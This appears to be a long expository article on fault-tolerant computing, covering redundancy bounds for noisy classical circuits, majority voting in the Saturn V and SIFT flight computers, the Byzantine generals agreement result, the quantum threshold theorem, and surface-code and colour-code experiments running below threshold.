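Correction takes time as well as parts. Pippenger proved that reliable formulas must have more layers than noise-free ones, but the proven minimum increase is small. According to Hajek and Weller, von Neumann's method uses roughly 31% of its layers for correction at an error rate of 0.1%, while Feder proved only that at least 0.2% are needed.

The redundancy required rises steeply as the gates' error rate approaches the limit. Pippenger estimated that three-input gates with an error rate one percentage point below 1/6 need about 150 layers of voting for each layer of computing. Each layer of voting in a formula triples the number of copies, so no one could build such a machine. The exact limits show what is possible in principle, but a practical design needs gates that err far less often.

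General circuits avoid this explosion because they can reuse results, and about L log L noisy gates can compute what L perfect gates can. Dobrushin and Ortyukov, who proved this, also argued in 1977 that some functions need that many noisy gates. Their example was parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n input bits is odd. Parity takes only about n perfect gates, but it is hard for noisy gates because misreading any one bit reverses the answer.

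Dobrushin and Ortyukov shifted part of each gate's noise onto its input wires. A k-input gate with error rate ε behaves like a somewhat less noisy gate whose input wires each flip their bit with probability ε/k. If an input bit enters the circuit on m wires, all m copies are wrong with probability (ε/k)^m, and nothing later in the circuit can recover the bit. To make it unlikely that any of the n input bits is lost this way, m must grow with the logarithm of n.

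The idea was sound but the proof was not. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, pointed out that it relied on the chance of losing exactly one bit. With a fixed number of wires per bit, this chance goes to zero as inputs are added, because the circuit then tends to lose several at once. They replaced the faulty step with a calculation of the chance of losing an odd number of bits, which is what makes the parity wrong. If p is the permitted error of the final answer, the average number of wires per input bit must be at least

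(ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2p))) / ln(k/ε).

For a million bits, two-input gates with a 1% error rate and a final error of 10%, this comes to three wires per bit. For a trillion bits, it is still less than six. Any design needs at least this many wires, but von Neumann's multiplexing uses thousands of lines per bundle. The logarithm therefore adds few wires, and most of the redundancy in multiplexing comes from its particular construction.

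*Reliable computation with noisy circuits and decision trees* (Reischuk and Schmeltz, 1991) extended the result to other functions. A function's sensitivity, or critical number, is the largest number s of bits in any single input that each change the answer when flipped alone. A reliable circuit for the function needs at least on the order of s log s gates. Péter Gács and Anna Gál proved a bound of the same form. The AND of n bits, for example, has sensitivity n, because when all the bits are on, switching off any one changes the answer.

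The logarithmic factor is a worst case. Pippenger and colleagues note that a broad class of functions needs only a constant factor of redundancy. Parity and AND need more because they involve so little computing per input bit, and the logarithmic factor comes mostly from reading the input. It can appear even when the computing is perfect. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) analyzes algorithms that compute without error but have a fixed probability of misreading a bit each time they read one. If that probability is 10%, deciding with 99% confidence whether at least 1,000 of a million bits are on takes between six and seven reads per bit on average, by the paper's formula. The number of reads per bit grows with the logarithm of the threshold (here 1,000) divided by the permitted error (here 1%).

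Romashchenko's *Reliable Computations Based on Locally Decodable Codes* (2005) also attributes the logarithmic overhead to encoding the input and decoding the answer with faulty parts. If the input and output are both in an error-correcting code, the number of processors has to grow only by a factor of about log n/log log n, and the computation slows down by a factor of about log log n. Each stored bit can be computed by adding any of many different pairs of other bits, so its processor can recompute it from a few of these pairs and take the majority result without decoding the data.

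### What the limits assume

The proofs that reliable computation is impossible above the noise limit rest on weaker assumptions than the constructions that achieve it just below the limit. Formulas fail above the limit even if their gates have different error rates, as long as every rate is above it. The constructions need every gate to fail with almost exactly the same probability, and Hajek and Weller called such gates "reliably unreliable". If three-input gates may fail less often than their stated error rate, the limit for formulas is known only to lie between 8.4% and 16.7%.

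Improving some of the gates can even do harm. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that at some error rate below 8.9%, formulas of two-input gates work if every gate has that rate, but fail for almost all functions if an adversary may make some of the gates perfect. The NAND construction suggests why. Near the limit, the two values of a bit correspond to signals that are on slightly more and slightly less than 60.8% of the time. For perfect gates the dividing line is 61.8%, so a run of them can push both signals the same way and erase the difference. Manufacturers can avoid the problem by testing gates and grouping similar ones together, but not if they print millions of gates on a chip and can't swap them afterwards.

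The exact limits also depend on errors sometimes cancelling. When errors are purely random, a gate whose inputs are wrong will sometimes err as well and so give the right answer by accident. Unger considered a fault that occurs only when a gate's inputs are correct, so that errors never cancel. Reliable computation is still possible at some constant error rate, but that rate is almost certainly much lower.

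All the exact limits also assume that gates fail independently. Romashchenko examined an extreme case where an adversary chooses and corrupts a small fixed fraction of the processors at every step. Computation on encoded data can survive this, but the number of processors the construction needs grows exponentially with the size of the original machine.

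## Majority voting in flight computers

Rocket and aircraft computers of the 1960s and 1970s differed from von Neumann's networks in two ways. Their parts failed at rates far below any of the noise limits, but a part that failed usually stayed failed, and nobody could repair it in flight. The chance that a given part is broken therefore grows during a mission, so the benefit of voting depends on the mission's length.

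### Triple modular redundancy

In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a module do the same work and a voter passes on the majority result. If one module survives the mission with probability R, and modules fail independently, at least two of the three survive with probability

3R² − 2R³.

This is the earlier formula for a three-way vote, written in terms of survival instead of error, so triplication helps only when R is above one half. A module with a constant failure rate and a mean time to failure T survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/T), which drops to one half at t = 0.69T. After 0.1T, a trio has a 97.5% chance of still working, compared with 90.5% for a single module. After 2T, the trio's chance is 5%, compared with 13.5% for a single module.

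On long missions, three modules with majority voting are less reliable than a single module because the vote needs two good copies. Once one copy has failed, the other two must both keep working, which is less likely than one module doing so. On average, a trio lasts five sixths as long as a single module. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy* describes a remedy in which the system, after the first failure, switches off the failed module and one of the two good ones, then runs on the last. With perfect switching, this raises the average life to four thirds of a single module's.

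Lyons and Vanderkulk instead applied voting to small modules. Like von Neumann, they gave each of the three copies of a module its own voter, so a failed voter spoils only one copy and no single failure can stop the machine.

In their example, the computer must run for its mean time to failure, and each voter has a probability v = 0.001 of failing in that time. If the designer divides the computer into m equal modules, each module fails with a probability of about 1/m. A trio fails when two of its three copies have lost either the module or its voter, which has a probability of about 3(1/m + v)². With m trios, the whole computer fails with a probability of about

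3m(1/m + v)² = 3/m + 6v + 3mv².

Dividing the computer more finely reduces the term 3/m, but it also takes more voters, which increases 3mv². The total is lowest at m = 1/v, where a module is as likely to fail as its voter. Lyons and Vanderkulk's fuller formula gives these results:

| Modules | Equipment, relative to one plain computer | Chance of surviving the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Plain computer | 1 | 37% |
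| 1 | 3.0 | 31% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 77% |
| 67 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 500 | 4.5 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 33 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 303 | 74% |

Dividing the machine into 67 modules brings most of the benefit with little more than triple the equipment. Triplicating the voters matters more as the number of modules grows, because if each trio had only one voter, any voter failure would stop the computer. With single voters, the best design would have about 55 modules and a 90% chance of survival, and using 1,000 modules would bring that chance back down to 37%.

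### The Saturn V computer

IBM applied this method in the Launch Vehicle Digital Computer, which guided the Saturn V rocket from launch until the Apollo spacecraft separated from it on the way to the Moon. According to *Application of redundancy in the Saturn 5 guidance and control system*, the system was too complex to be reliable enough for the mission without redundancy.

The designers divided the computer's logic into seven modules, built three copies of each, and used majority voting on about ten outputs per module. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, this made the logic about 20 times more reliable over 250 hours, using about three and a half times as many components. Without redundancy, the logic had a calculated 95.5% chance of lasting that long. From that baseline, a single vote among three complete copies would make failure about 8 times less likely, and seven equal modules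 with perfect voters would make it 50 times less likely. The reported factor of 20 lies between the two, as expected if voters can fail and modules differ in size.

The mission was also short. Decher (1966), in *The Astrionics System of Saturn Launch Vehicles*, gave the rocket's upper-stage electronics an operating life of seven hours, limited by their batteries and cooling water. The logic without redundancy had a mean time to failure of over 5,000 hours, so the computer operated far short of the point where triplication starts to reduce reliability. If the rocket's guidance failed, the spacecraft's guidance system could steer the second and third stages.

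Voting hides the failure of a single copy of a module, which is dangerous before launch. If one copy has already failed at lift-off, both of the others must keep working, and the machine is less reliable than one without redundancy. The Saturn computer therefore had disagreement detectors, circuits that signalled the ground equipment whenever the inputs to a voter differed.

The memory needed only two copies because it used parity checks instead of voting. Each copy's check showed whether a stored word was damaged. When a check failed, the computer switched to the other copy and rewrote both from the good one. It lost data only if both copies failed at the same location at the same time.

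### SIFT and the inconsistent clock

In a note on the SIFT project, Leslie Lamport recalled that NASA began funding research on reliable computers when it became clear that computers would fly commercial aircraft. SRI International designed SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental computer, in the 1970s for fuel-saving aircraft that would be unstable without constant correction by a computer. *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984) gives the target as less than one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight.

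SIFT ran each critical task on several ordinary minicomputers, which read one another's results and voted on them in software. In *SIFT*, Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) estimated that each processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, two of three processors would fail on about three in a million ten-hour flights, which is 3,000 times the target of one in a billion. Five processors with a simple vote would still fail ten times too often.

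SIFT therefore identified failed processors and moved their tasks to others. A system of five processors could then lose three and still have two that agreed. The chance of losing four in one flight is about five in a trillion. The larger risk is that a second processor fails while the system is moving tasks away from the first, which Wensley and colleagues counted as a total failure. At the failure rates they used, the move must take less than about two seconds to keep this risk within the target.

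The processors also had to keep their clocks within 50 microseconds of one another. In the usual method, each of three clocks read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values, on the theory that one bad clock could not pull the middle value outside the range of the good ones.

Wensley and colleagues described how this fails. Suppose that clock A is slightly ahead of clock B, and that clock C is faulty. C's pulse is so weak that the slightly different detectors in A and B disagree about when it arrives, with A reading C as ahead of A and B reading C as behind B. Each good clock's own value is then the middle of the three it compares, so neither makes a correction, and A and B drift apart until the system fails.

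Engineers call a fault arbitrary, or Byzantine, when the faulty unit may do anything, including send different values to different receivers. In von Neumann's model, both branches of a split wire always carried the same bit, so a unit could not send conflicting signals. Majority voting needs a similar guarantee, because fault-free copies of a program may disagree if they start from different inputs. The problem is worst for data from a single source, such as one sensor.

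### Why three units cannot tolerate one fault

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that units exchanging ordinary messages can guarantee agreement despite f arbitrary faults only if there are at least 3f + 1 units, so three units cannot guarantee agreement with even one such fault.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the result with a story. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The lieutenants can compare the orders they received.

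Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first lieutenant, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant must attack, because that was the loyal commander's order.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully tells the first that his order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further rounds of messages can help.

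A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, every loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same decision, even if he sent them conflicting orders.

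The bound for larger groups follows from the case of three. If 3f units could tolerate f faults, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each simulating f units, and they cannot. Tolerating more faults also takes many more messages. With the 1982 method, agreeing on one order takes 9 messages among four units and 156 among seven, the fewest units that can tolerate two faults.

Signed messages remove the need for the extra units. Each sender attaches an authenticator, a code that only the sender can produce but others can check, so the treacherous lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, both lieutenants see that he is the traitor and fall back on the same default. Agreement is then possible with any number of faulty units, although a majority vote on results still needs 2f + 1 units to outvote f faulty ones.

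In a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport argued that many designers had mistakenly rejected this cheaper option because they assumed it required expensive cryptography. The codes only have to withstand random faults, not an intelligent forger.

Lamport also wrote that before the 1980 paper, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. A former Boeing engineer told him in 1997 that the company's airliner designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that those working on military aircraft and the space station had not understood it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, describes Byzantine failures observed in real systems.

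### Counting faulty units and measuring error rates

The thresholds in the previous sections limit how often each component errs at random, and failure remains possible even below them. The 3f + 1 bound instead limits how many units are faulty at the same time. Within that limit, agreement is certain even if the faulty units behave in the worst possible way. However, the bound cannot be used to predict how often more than f units will fail.

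To estimate the chance that fewer than a third of the units are faulty, a designer needs a failure rate and an assumption that units fail independently. If each unit is faulty with probability p, a large group will almost always have fewer than a third of its units faulty as long as p is below one third. For a plain majority vote, which only needs fewer than half the units to be faulty, the limit on p is one half.

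In a small system, the fourth unit can also fail. With SIFT's failure rate and no reassignment of tasks, four processors have about a six-in-a-million chance of two failures in a ten-hour flight, twice the chance for three processors. But a single inconsistent fault can also make a three-processor system fail, so the fourth is worth adding if more than about one fault in a thousand is inconsistent. Wensley and colleagues did not try to estimate this share. They reasoned that with such a strict target, they could ignore a type of failure only if they could prove it was sufficiently improbable.

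SIFT's reliability figure remained a calculation, because failures as rare as its target required would take far too long to observe in any test. The engineers planned to inject faults and measure how quickly the system recovered, but Goldberg and colleagues report that debugging used up the resources for this. SRI delivered a working machine to NASA, and an automatic theorem prover verified the main chain of reasoning from the fault-masking design to the program code.

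That calculation covered only hardware faults, which Wensley and colleagues assumed to be uncorrelated because the processors were electrically isolated. Isolation does not protect against software errors. Identical processors that run the same faulty program on the same inputs produce the same wrong answer, so the vote is unanimous and the disagreement detectors do not trigger. The agreement methods make this more certain by ensuring that the inputs match. Goldberg and colleagues stated that SIFT's design did not address incorrect flight-control programs.

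## The threshold theorem for quantum computers

Quantum computers face the problem that von Neumann studied, because their components err often and at random. They also seem to rule out his remedies, because majority votes, duplicate memories and checkpoints all involve copying or reading data, and quantum mechanics limits both.

A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and leaves the qubit in the state that was found, so the combination is lost. Quantum algorithms make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, which requires the machine to preserve combinations of the states of many qubits throughout the computation. Stray contact with the surroundings acts like a measurement and destroys these combinations, a process called decoherence.

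### The doubts of the mid-1990s

In April 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers, which would break widely used encryption. Shor (2022) recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* that the physicist Rolf Landauer raised the main objection at a conference that May. Without error correction, a computation of N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N, and factoring numbers of cryptographic size takes about a billion steps. Experimental physicists thought such accuracy was impossible. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) quotes two of them, Haroche and Raimond, who called the quantum computer the computer scientist's dream but "the experimenter's nightmare."

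Also in 1994, Unruh estimated in *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* that a machine at one degree above absolute zero would have about a billionth of a second before heat made decoherence much harder to hold off. Factoring a 1,000-bit number takes at least a million steps, so the machine would have to run at the frequency of light to finish in that time. Unruh also considered repeating the whole computation until one run escaped decoherence. Multiplying the factors together would show with certainty whether a run had succeeded, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the number, which cancels the advantage of a quantum computer.

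Preskill's *Reliable Quantum Computers*, based on a December 1996 talk, gives four reasons why quantum error correction had looked doubtful as recently as mid-1995. First, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied (the no-cloning theorem). Second, finding an error requires a measurement, which may destroy the data. Third, errors are continuous, so a gate can turn a qubit slightly too far, and these small errors add up. Fourth, a qubit can suffer a phase error, which changes the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ to a|0⟩ − b|1⟩ and has no counterpart in an ordinary bit.

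The ban on copying quantum states seemed to rule out most classical methods of handling errors. Saving a checkpoint and continuing the computation requires copying the state. Repair by majority also requires copying, as Shor explains, because turning four good copies and one bad one into five good ones means making a new copy.

### Checks that reveal the error and not the data

Error-correcting codes avoid copying by spreading one qubit over several. The simplest quantum code turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

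a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

The three qubits share one combination of 0 and 1, and measuring any one of them would determine the values of all three. They are not three copies of the qubit, because each copy would have its own combination.

Suppose the first qubit flips, giving a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. In both terms, the first two qubits now differ and the last two agree, so measuring only whether neighbouring qubits agree gives the same result whatever a and b are. To compare two qubits, the machine takes an extra qubit set to 0, flips it once for each of the two that is 1, and measures only the extra one. Preskill's rule for this is "Copy the errors, not the data." The results of these checks form the syndrome. "Differ, agree" points to the first qubit, "differ, differ" to the middle one and "agree, differ" to the last. The machine then flips that qubit back without having extracted any information about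 the data.

Asher Peres had described the three-qubit code in 1985 for ordinary computing with quantum parts, where he could ignore phase errors. The code makes phase errors three times as likely, because one on any of the three qubits changes the sign of b. Shor noticed that a standard operation, the Hadamard transformation, turns phase errors into bit flips and vice versa. Applying it to the three-qubit code gives a second code that corrects phase errors. Encoding a qubit with one of these codes, and then each of the three resulting qubits with the other, produces a nine-qubit code that corrects any error on a single qubit.

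Andrew Steane and Shor each found a shorter code, based on Hamming's seven-bit code. Hamming's three parity checks locate a bit flip, and the same checks after a Hadamard transformation locate a phase error. The code thus uses seven qubits and six checks to protect one logical qubit, the encoded qubit on which the algorithm works.

The checks also solve the problem of continuous errors. If a gate turns one qubit six degrees too far, the block is in a combination of the correct state and one in which that qubit has flipped. The flipped state has a probability of about 0.27%. Measuring the syndrome forces the block into one state or the other. In about 99.73% of cases the result is "no error", and the measurement has removed the excess rotation. Otherwise the qubit has flipped completely, and the syndrome locates the flip. Any error on one qubit, including one caused by contact with the surroundings,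 is a combination of four possibilities: no change, a bit flip, a phase error, or both errors together. A code that can correct these can therefore correct any error on a single qubit.

Two bit flips in a seven-qubit block cause the code to fail. The checks wrongly identify a third qubit as the faulty one, and flipping that qubit flips the encoded data. If errors on different qubits are independent, the probability of this failure is proportional to the square of the error rate, so coding helps when errors are rare. Preskill reports that suitable codes can preserve a stored qubit as long as the error probability for each physical qubit is below about 19%, but only if the encoding and correction are flawless.

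### Correcting errors with faulty parts

Measuring a syndrome is a small quantum computation, with gates and extra qubits that can fail, and it can also spread errors. The checks usually use the controlled-NOT gate, which flips a target qubit when a control qubit is 1. Even when the gate works perfectly, it passes bit flips from the control to the target and phase errors from the target to the control. If one extra qubit is the target for four data qubits, a single phase error on it can spread to two or more of them, which is more than the code can correct.

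In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (1996), Shor showed how to prevent this. For Steane's code, his method uses four extra qubits per check, and each interacts with only one data qubit. The machine prepares the four in a joint state that can reveal only the parity of those data qubits, tests that state, and discards it if the test fails. Because a faulty measurement could prompt a harmful correction, the machine repeats the syndrome measurement until it gets the same result twice in a row. Measuring all six checks once takes 24 extra qubits.

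The machine must also compute without decoding, since a decoded qubit is unprotected. For some operations, it can apply a gate separately to each qubit of a block, or to matching qubits of two blocks. An error can then pass to another block but cannot multiply inside one. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, explains that no useful code allows every operation a quantum computer needs to be done this way. The remaining operations consume specially prepared qubits, often in states called magic states. The machine prepares these separately and throws away any that fail a test, so preparation errors do not reach the data.

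With these methods, Shor reduced the accuracy needed for a computation of N gates from about 1/N to 1/(log N)^c, for some constant c. This was an enormous improvement, but the gates still had to get better as computations got longer. Larger codes do not remove this requirement, because they take longer to check and new errors arrive in the meantime. Preskill estimated that a code able to correct m errors fails with a probability of roughly

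(m^b p)^(m+1),

where p is the usual symbol in this field for the component error rate ε, and b is about 4 for Shor's procedure. At an error rate of one in a million, the formula favours a code that corrects about ten errors. A code that corrects 32 errors would be useless, because it would collect them faster than it could find them.

### Concatenation and the theorem

Concatenation avoids this limit by applying a small code repeatedly. The designer encodes a qubit in seven others, then encodes each of the seven in seven more, and so on. Every level has its own error correction, which runs most often at the lowest levels, where errors arrive fastest.

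A fault-tolerant gadget is a group of components that performs one operation on encoded data and then corrects errors. With a code that corrects one error, a well-designed gadget still works if any one of its components fails, because the damage stays small enough for the next correction to remove. It takes two failures to produce a wrong result. If c is the number of pairs of components that could cause this, and each component fails independently with probability p, the gadget fails with probability at most

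c·p².

This is smaller than p whenever p < 1/c, so the threshold is p_th = 1/c, and the error rate after one level of encoding is at most p_th(p/p_th)². The designer then builds a second-level gadget by replacing every component of the first with a complete gadget. Its error rate is at most c(c·p²)², and each further level squares the ratio p/p_th again. After L levels, the error rate is at most

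p_th · (p/p_th)^(2^L).

The error rate falls for the same reason as in repeated majority votes, where each round turned a small error η into about 3η². For a threshold of 1%, the formula gives these logical error rates:

| Levels of encoding | Components err 0.1% of the time | Components err 0.5% of the time | Data qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 7 |
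| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 49 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 343 |
| 4 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,401 |

Above the threshold, the same squaring raises the error bound with each level. At a component error rate of 2%, the bound rises to 4% after one level and 16% after two.

The simple argument is incomplete because a failure in the correction before an operation can combine with a failure in the operation itself, so the two cannot be counted separately. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill (2006), in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, therefore counted pairs of failures in a larger unit, made up of the operation and the corrections on both sides of it. Neighbouring units then share a correction, and one faulty correction can spoil both. When that happens, their proof counts the shared correction as part of the later unit only. The proof uses the locations of failures but not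 their effects, so it holds even when each failed component does the worst possible damage.

The number of components grows slowly with the length of the computation. If a gadget has g components, L levels multiply the size of the machine by g^L. To run N gates with a total failure probability of at most δ, the designer needs

2^L ≥ log(p_th·N/δ) / log(p_th/p).

The number of levels therefore grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of N. Since g^L = (2^L)^(log₂ g), the overhead per gate grows as (log N)^(log₂ g). With a component error rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 1%, running a billion gates with a 99% chance of success requires 2^L to be at least 9, which means four levels. Four levels would also suffice for 10¹⁶ gates.

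The power of the logarithm can be large, however. A gadget of 100 components gives a power of 6.6, and four levels of concatenation would then need 100 million components per gate. Noisy classical circuits need only the first power.

The threshold theorem says that an ideal quantum circuit of N gates can run on noisy hardware to any required accuracy if the component error rate is below a fixed threshold that does not depend on N. The number of gates in the noisy circuit is about N times a power of log N. Several groups proved versions of the theorem within months of Shor's paper, and it was in place two and a half years after the factoring algorithm. In August 1996, Knill and Laflamme's *Concatenated Quantum Codes* showed that a threshold exists for storing a qubit. Aharonov and Ben-Or; Kitaev; and Knill, Laflamme and Zurek then independently established thresholds for computation, and Preskill's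 group at the California Institute of Technology reached the same conclusion.

### Estimates of the threshold

The first thresholds were low. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, estimated theirs at about one error in a million operations. In 2006, Aliferis and colleagues proved that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or about one error in 37,000 operations, the best rigorous value at the time. They raised the bound partly by using a computer to find which pairs of failures are harmful, since many are not.

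These values are low because even a small code needs large gadgets. To prove a threshold of 1% by this method, a gadget could contain at most 100 harmful pairs of components, and a gadget with only 15 components has 105 pairs, harmful or not. A machine may still work at error rates above the proven value. Knill's numerical calculations, which Aliferis and colleagues discuss, suggested that a different design could tolerate error rates of about 3%.

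The surface code, which grew out of Kitaev's work, has a high threshold and a layout that suits real hardware. Its qubits sit on a flat grid, and each check involves at most four neighbours. A single bit flip in the interior makes the two checks on either side of it fail. A chain of flips makes only the checks at its ends fail. A classical computer therefore pairs up the failed checks and looks for the shortest chains that could explain them. This procedure corrupts the encoded data only if the flips and the attempted corrections together form a chain from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. The code distance, d, is the length of the shortest such chain.

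A larger grid has a larger distance, but each check still involves at most four qubits. The surface code can therefore grow without concatenation or the increasingly complicated checks that limited earlier large codes. Watrous puts its threshold between 0.1% and 1%, and *Quantum Computing* (2019), a set of lecture notes, uses 1% as a round figure for what fault tolerance requires. For the closely related toric code, the limit is about 10% if the checks are perfect. Most of the difference comes from using faulty equipment to find errors. Experimenters have since run surface codes below their threshold.

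### What the theorem assumes

A quantum computer must work on many qubits at once, because while it corrects one block, the others keep collecting errors. A machine that performs one operation at a time therefore falls further behind as it grows. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, expressed this as a minimum speed. If q qubits can each wait for a time t before losing their data, the machine must perform well over q/t operations per unit of time. For a million qubits that last 100 microseconds, that is well over ten billion operations per second.

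It also needs a steady supply of fresh qubits in a known state. Error correction moves disorder from the data into the extra qubits rather than destroying it, so the machine must then reset or replace those qubits. Aharonov and Ben-Or point out in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* that fault tolerance requires an exponentially larger circuit if all the qubits have to be present from the start.

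Most versions of the theorem also assume that an ordinary computer interprets the syndromes without error. In practice, its speed is a greater concern than its accuracy. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this computer can safely lag behind during many operations, because the machine can keep a record of the corrections and apply them later. But operations that use magic states must wait for up-to-date results. The waiting qubits collect errors, and a long enough delay can push the effective error rate above the threshold. The paper cites an estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number requires one such operation about 3.7 billion times, so a one-microsecond delay each time would add about an hour.

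The last major assumption is that failures are not too strongly correlated. The gadget argument works only if double failures are about as rare as p², so it fails if a common cause often strikes two components of the same gadget. Failures don't have to be strictly independent, however. Knill and colleagues require only that any k given places in the circuit all fail with probability at most p^k, and Aharonov and Ben-Or allow correlations that fade exponentially with distance and time. Systematic errors, such as a gate that always turns qubits slightly too far, are also allowed, but within a stricter limit. Their amplitudes can add up, so the proof has to restrict the amplitude of the error instead of its probability, which is the square of the amplitude. An amplitude of 1% corresponds to a probability of only 0.01%.

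Knill and colleagues warned that real devices may violate even these weaker conditions. In one early design, every two-qubit gate used the same shared connection, which could carry errors from one gate to the next unless the machine cleared it between uses. Qubits can also leak into physical states that represent neither 0 nor 1, and ordinary corrections do not bring them back.

Unlike most of the quantum proofs, von Neumann's model had no reliable parts, even for correction. Those proofs assume that the extra qubits and the gates that measure syndromes are noisy, but that the computer interpreting the results is reliable. Aharonov and Ben-Or showed that a threshold still exists without this reliable computer, using only noisy quantum operations for the correction. The answer must then stay encoded, as in von Neumann's bundles of wires, for its error to fall well below that of a single gate.

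Unlike the exact limits for noisy logic formulas, a quantum threshold is an error rate that a particular code and set of gadgets can tolerate, and a better design may tolerate more.

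## Quantum processors that run below the threshold

The threshold theorem predicts that, below the threshold, a larger code should make fewer logical errors, and each increase in size should divide the error rate by about the same factor. Since 2024, experiments on superconducting chips and trapped ions have confirmed this for small codes.

### The scaling law

In a surface code of distance 7, only a chain of at least seven bit flips can change the encoded data undetected, but four flips along such a chain can be enough to do the damage. The decoder, the program that looks for the shortest explanation of the failed checks, then blames the other three qubits and flips them, which completes the chain. In general, it takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors to defeat a code of distance d, and the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

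(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the component error rate and p_th is the threshold.

The suppression factor, Λ, is the factor by which the logical error rate falls when the code distance grows by two. According to the formula, Λ is p_th/p, so it measures how far below the threshold a machine operates. At the threshold, Λ is 1 and enlarging the code does not reduce the logical error rate. If the component error rate is a tenth of the threshold, Λ is 10. Λ corresponds to the factor by which each extra pair of copies reduces the error rate in a majority vote.

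In a real processor, gates, measurements and idle periods have different error rates, so the processor has no single p. Experimenters therefore find Λ by measuring the logical error rate at several code distances.

### Google's surface-code memory

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) reported the first clear crossing of the threshold. The experiment used a chip with 105 superconducting qubits on a square grid. Its distance-7 code used 101 of them: 49 held the data, 48 measured the checks and 4 helped remove leakage out of the 0 and 1 states.

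In each run, the team stored a known logical state, repeated the checks for up to 250 cycles of 1.1 microseconds, and then read out the data qubits to see whether the decoder recovered the stored state. They repeated this with nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on parts of the same grid, and averaged the results for each size so that one patch of good qubits would not distort the comparison. The distance-7 code had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle, and Λ was 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

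The team also pushed the machine over the threshold by adding errors of adjustable strength. Without added errors, between 8% and 9% of the checks detected an error in each cycle. As this share rose, the advantage of the larger codes shrank, and at about 20% it disappeared. Below that point, the logical error rate rose less steeply with the physical error rate than the scaling law predicts, with an exponent about 80% of the expected value. The team suspected that correlated errors caused the difference.

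These results relied on decoding the data after the experiment. On a second chip with 72 qubits, a faster decoder kept pace with a distance-5 code for up to a million cycles. It was less accurate, with an error rate of 0.35% per cycle compared with 0.27% for the slower method, but Λ was still about 2.0. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) points out that Google's experiment stored a single logical qubit and performed no logical operations on it.

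### Quantinuum's colour code

In *Beyond NISQ* (2025), Preskill hoped that better hardware would bring larger values of Λ, and eventually logical two-qubit gates much more accurate than physical ones. The company Quantinuum reported both in October 2026. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), Lavasani, Reed and colleagues used its Helios processor, which stores qubits in barium ions and moves the ions around a trap so that any two can interact.

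Their code, the triangular colour code, places data qubits at the corners of a honeycomb pattern, and each check involves four or six of them. At distance d, it needs (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits and one fewer to measure the checks. That makes 13, 37 and 73 qubits for distances 3, 5 and 7, compared with 17, 49 and 97 for a surface code. The team ran 20 rounds of checks in each run and counted the runs in which the decoder got the final logical value wrong:

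| Distance | Qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

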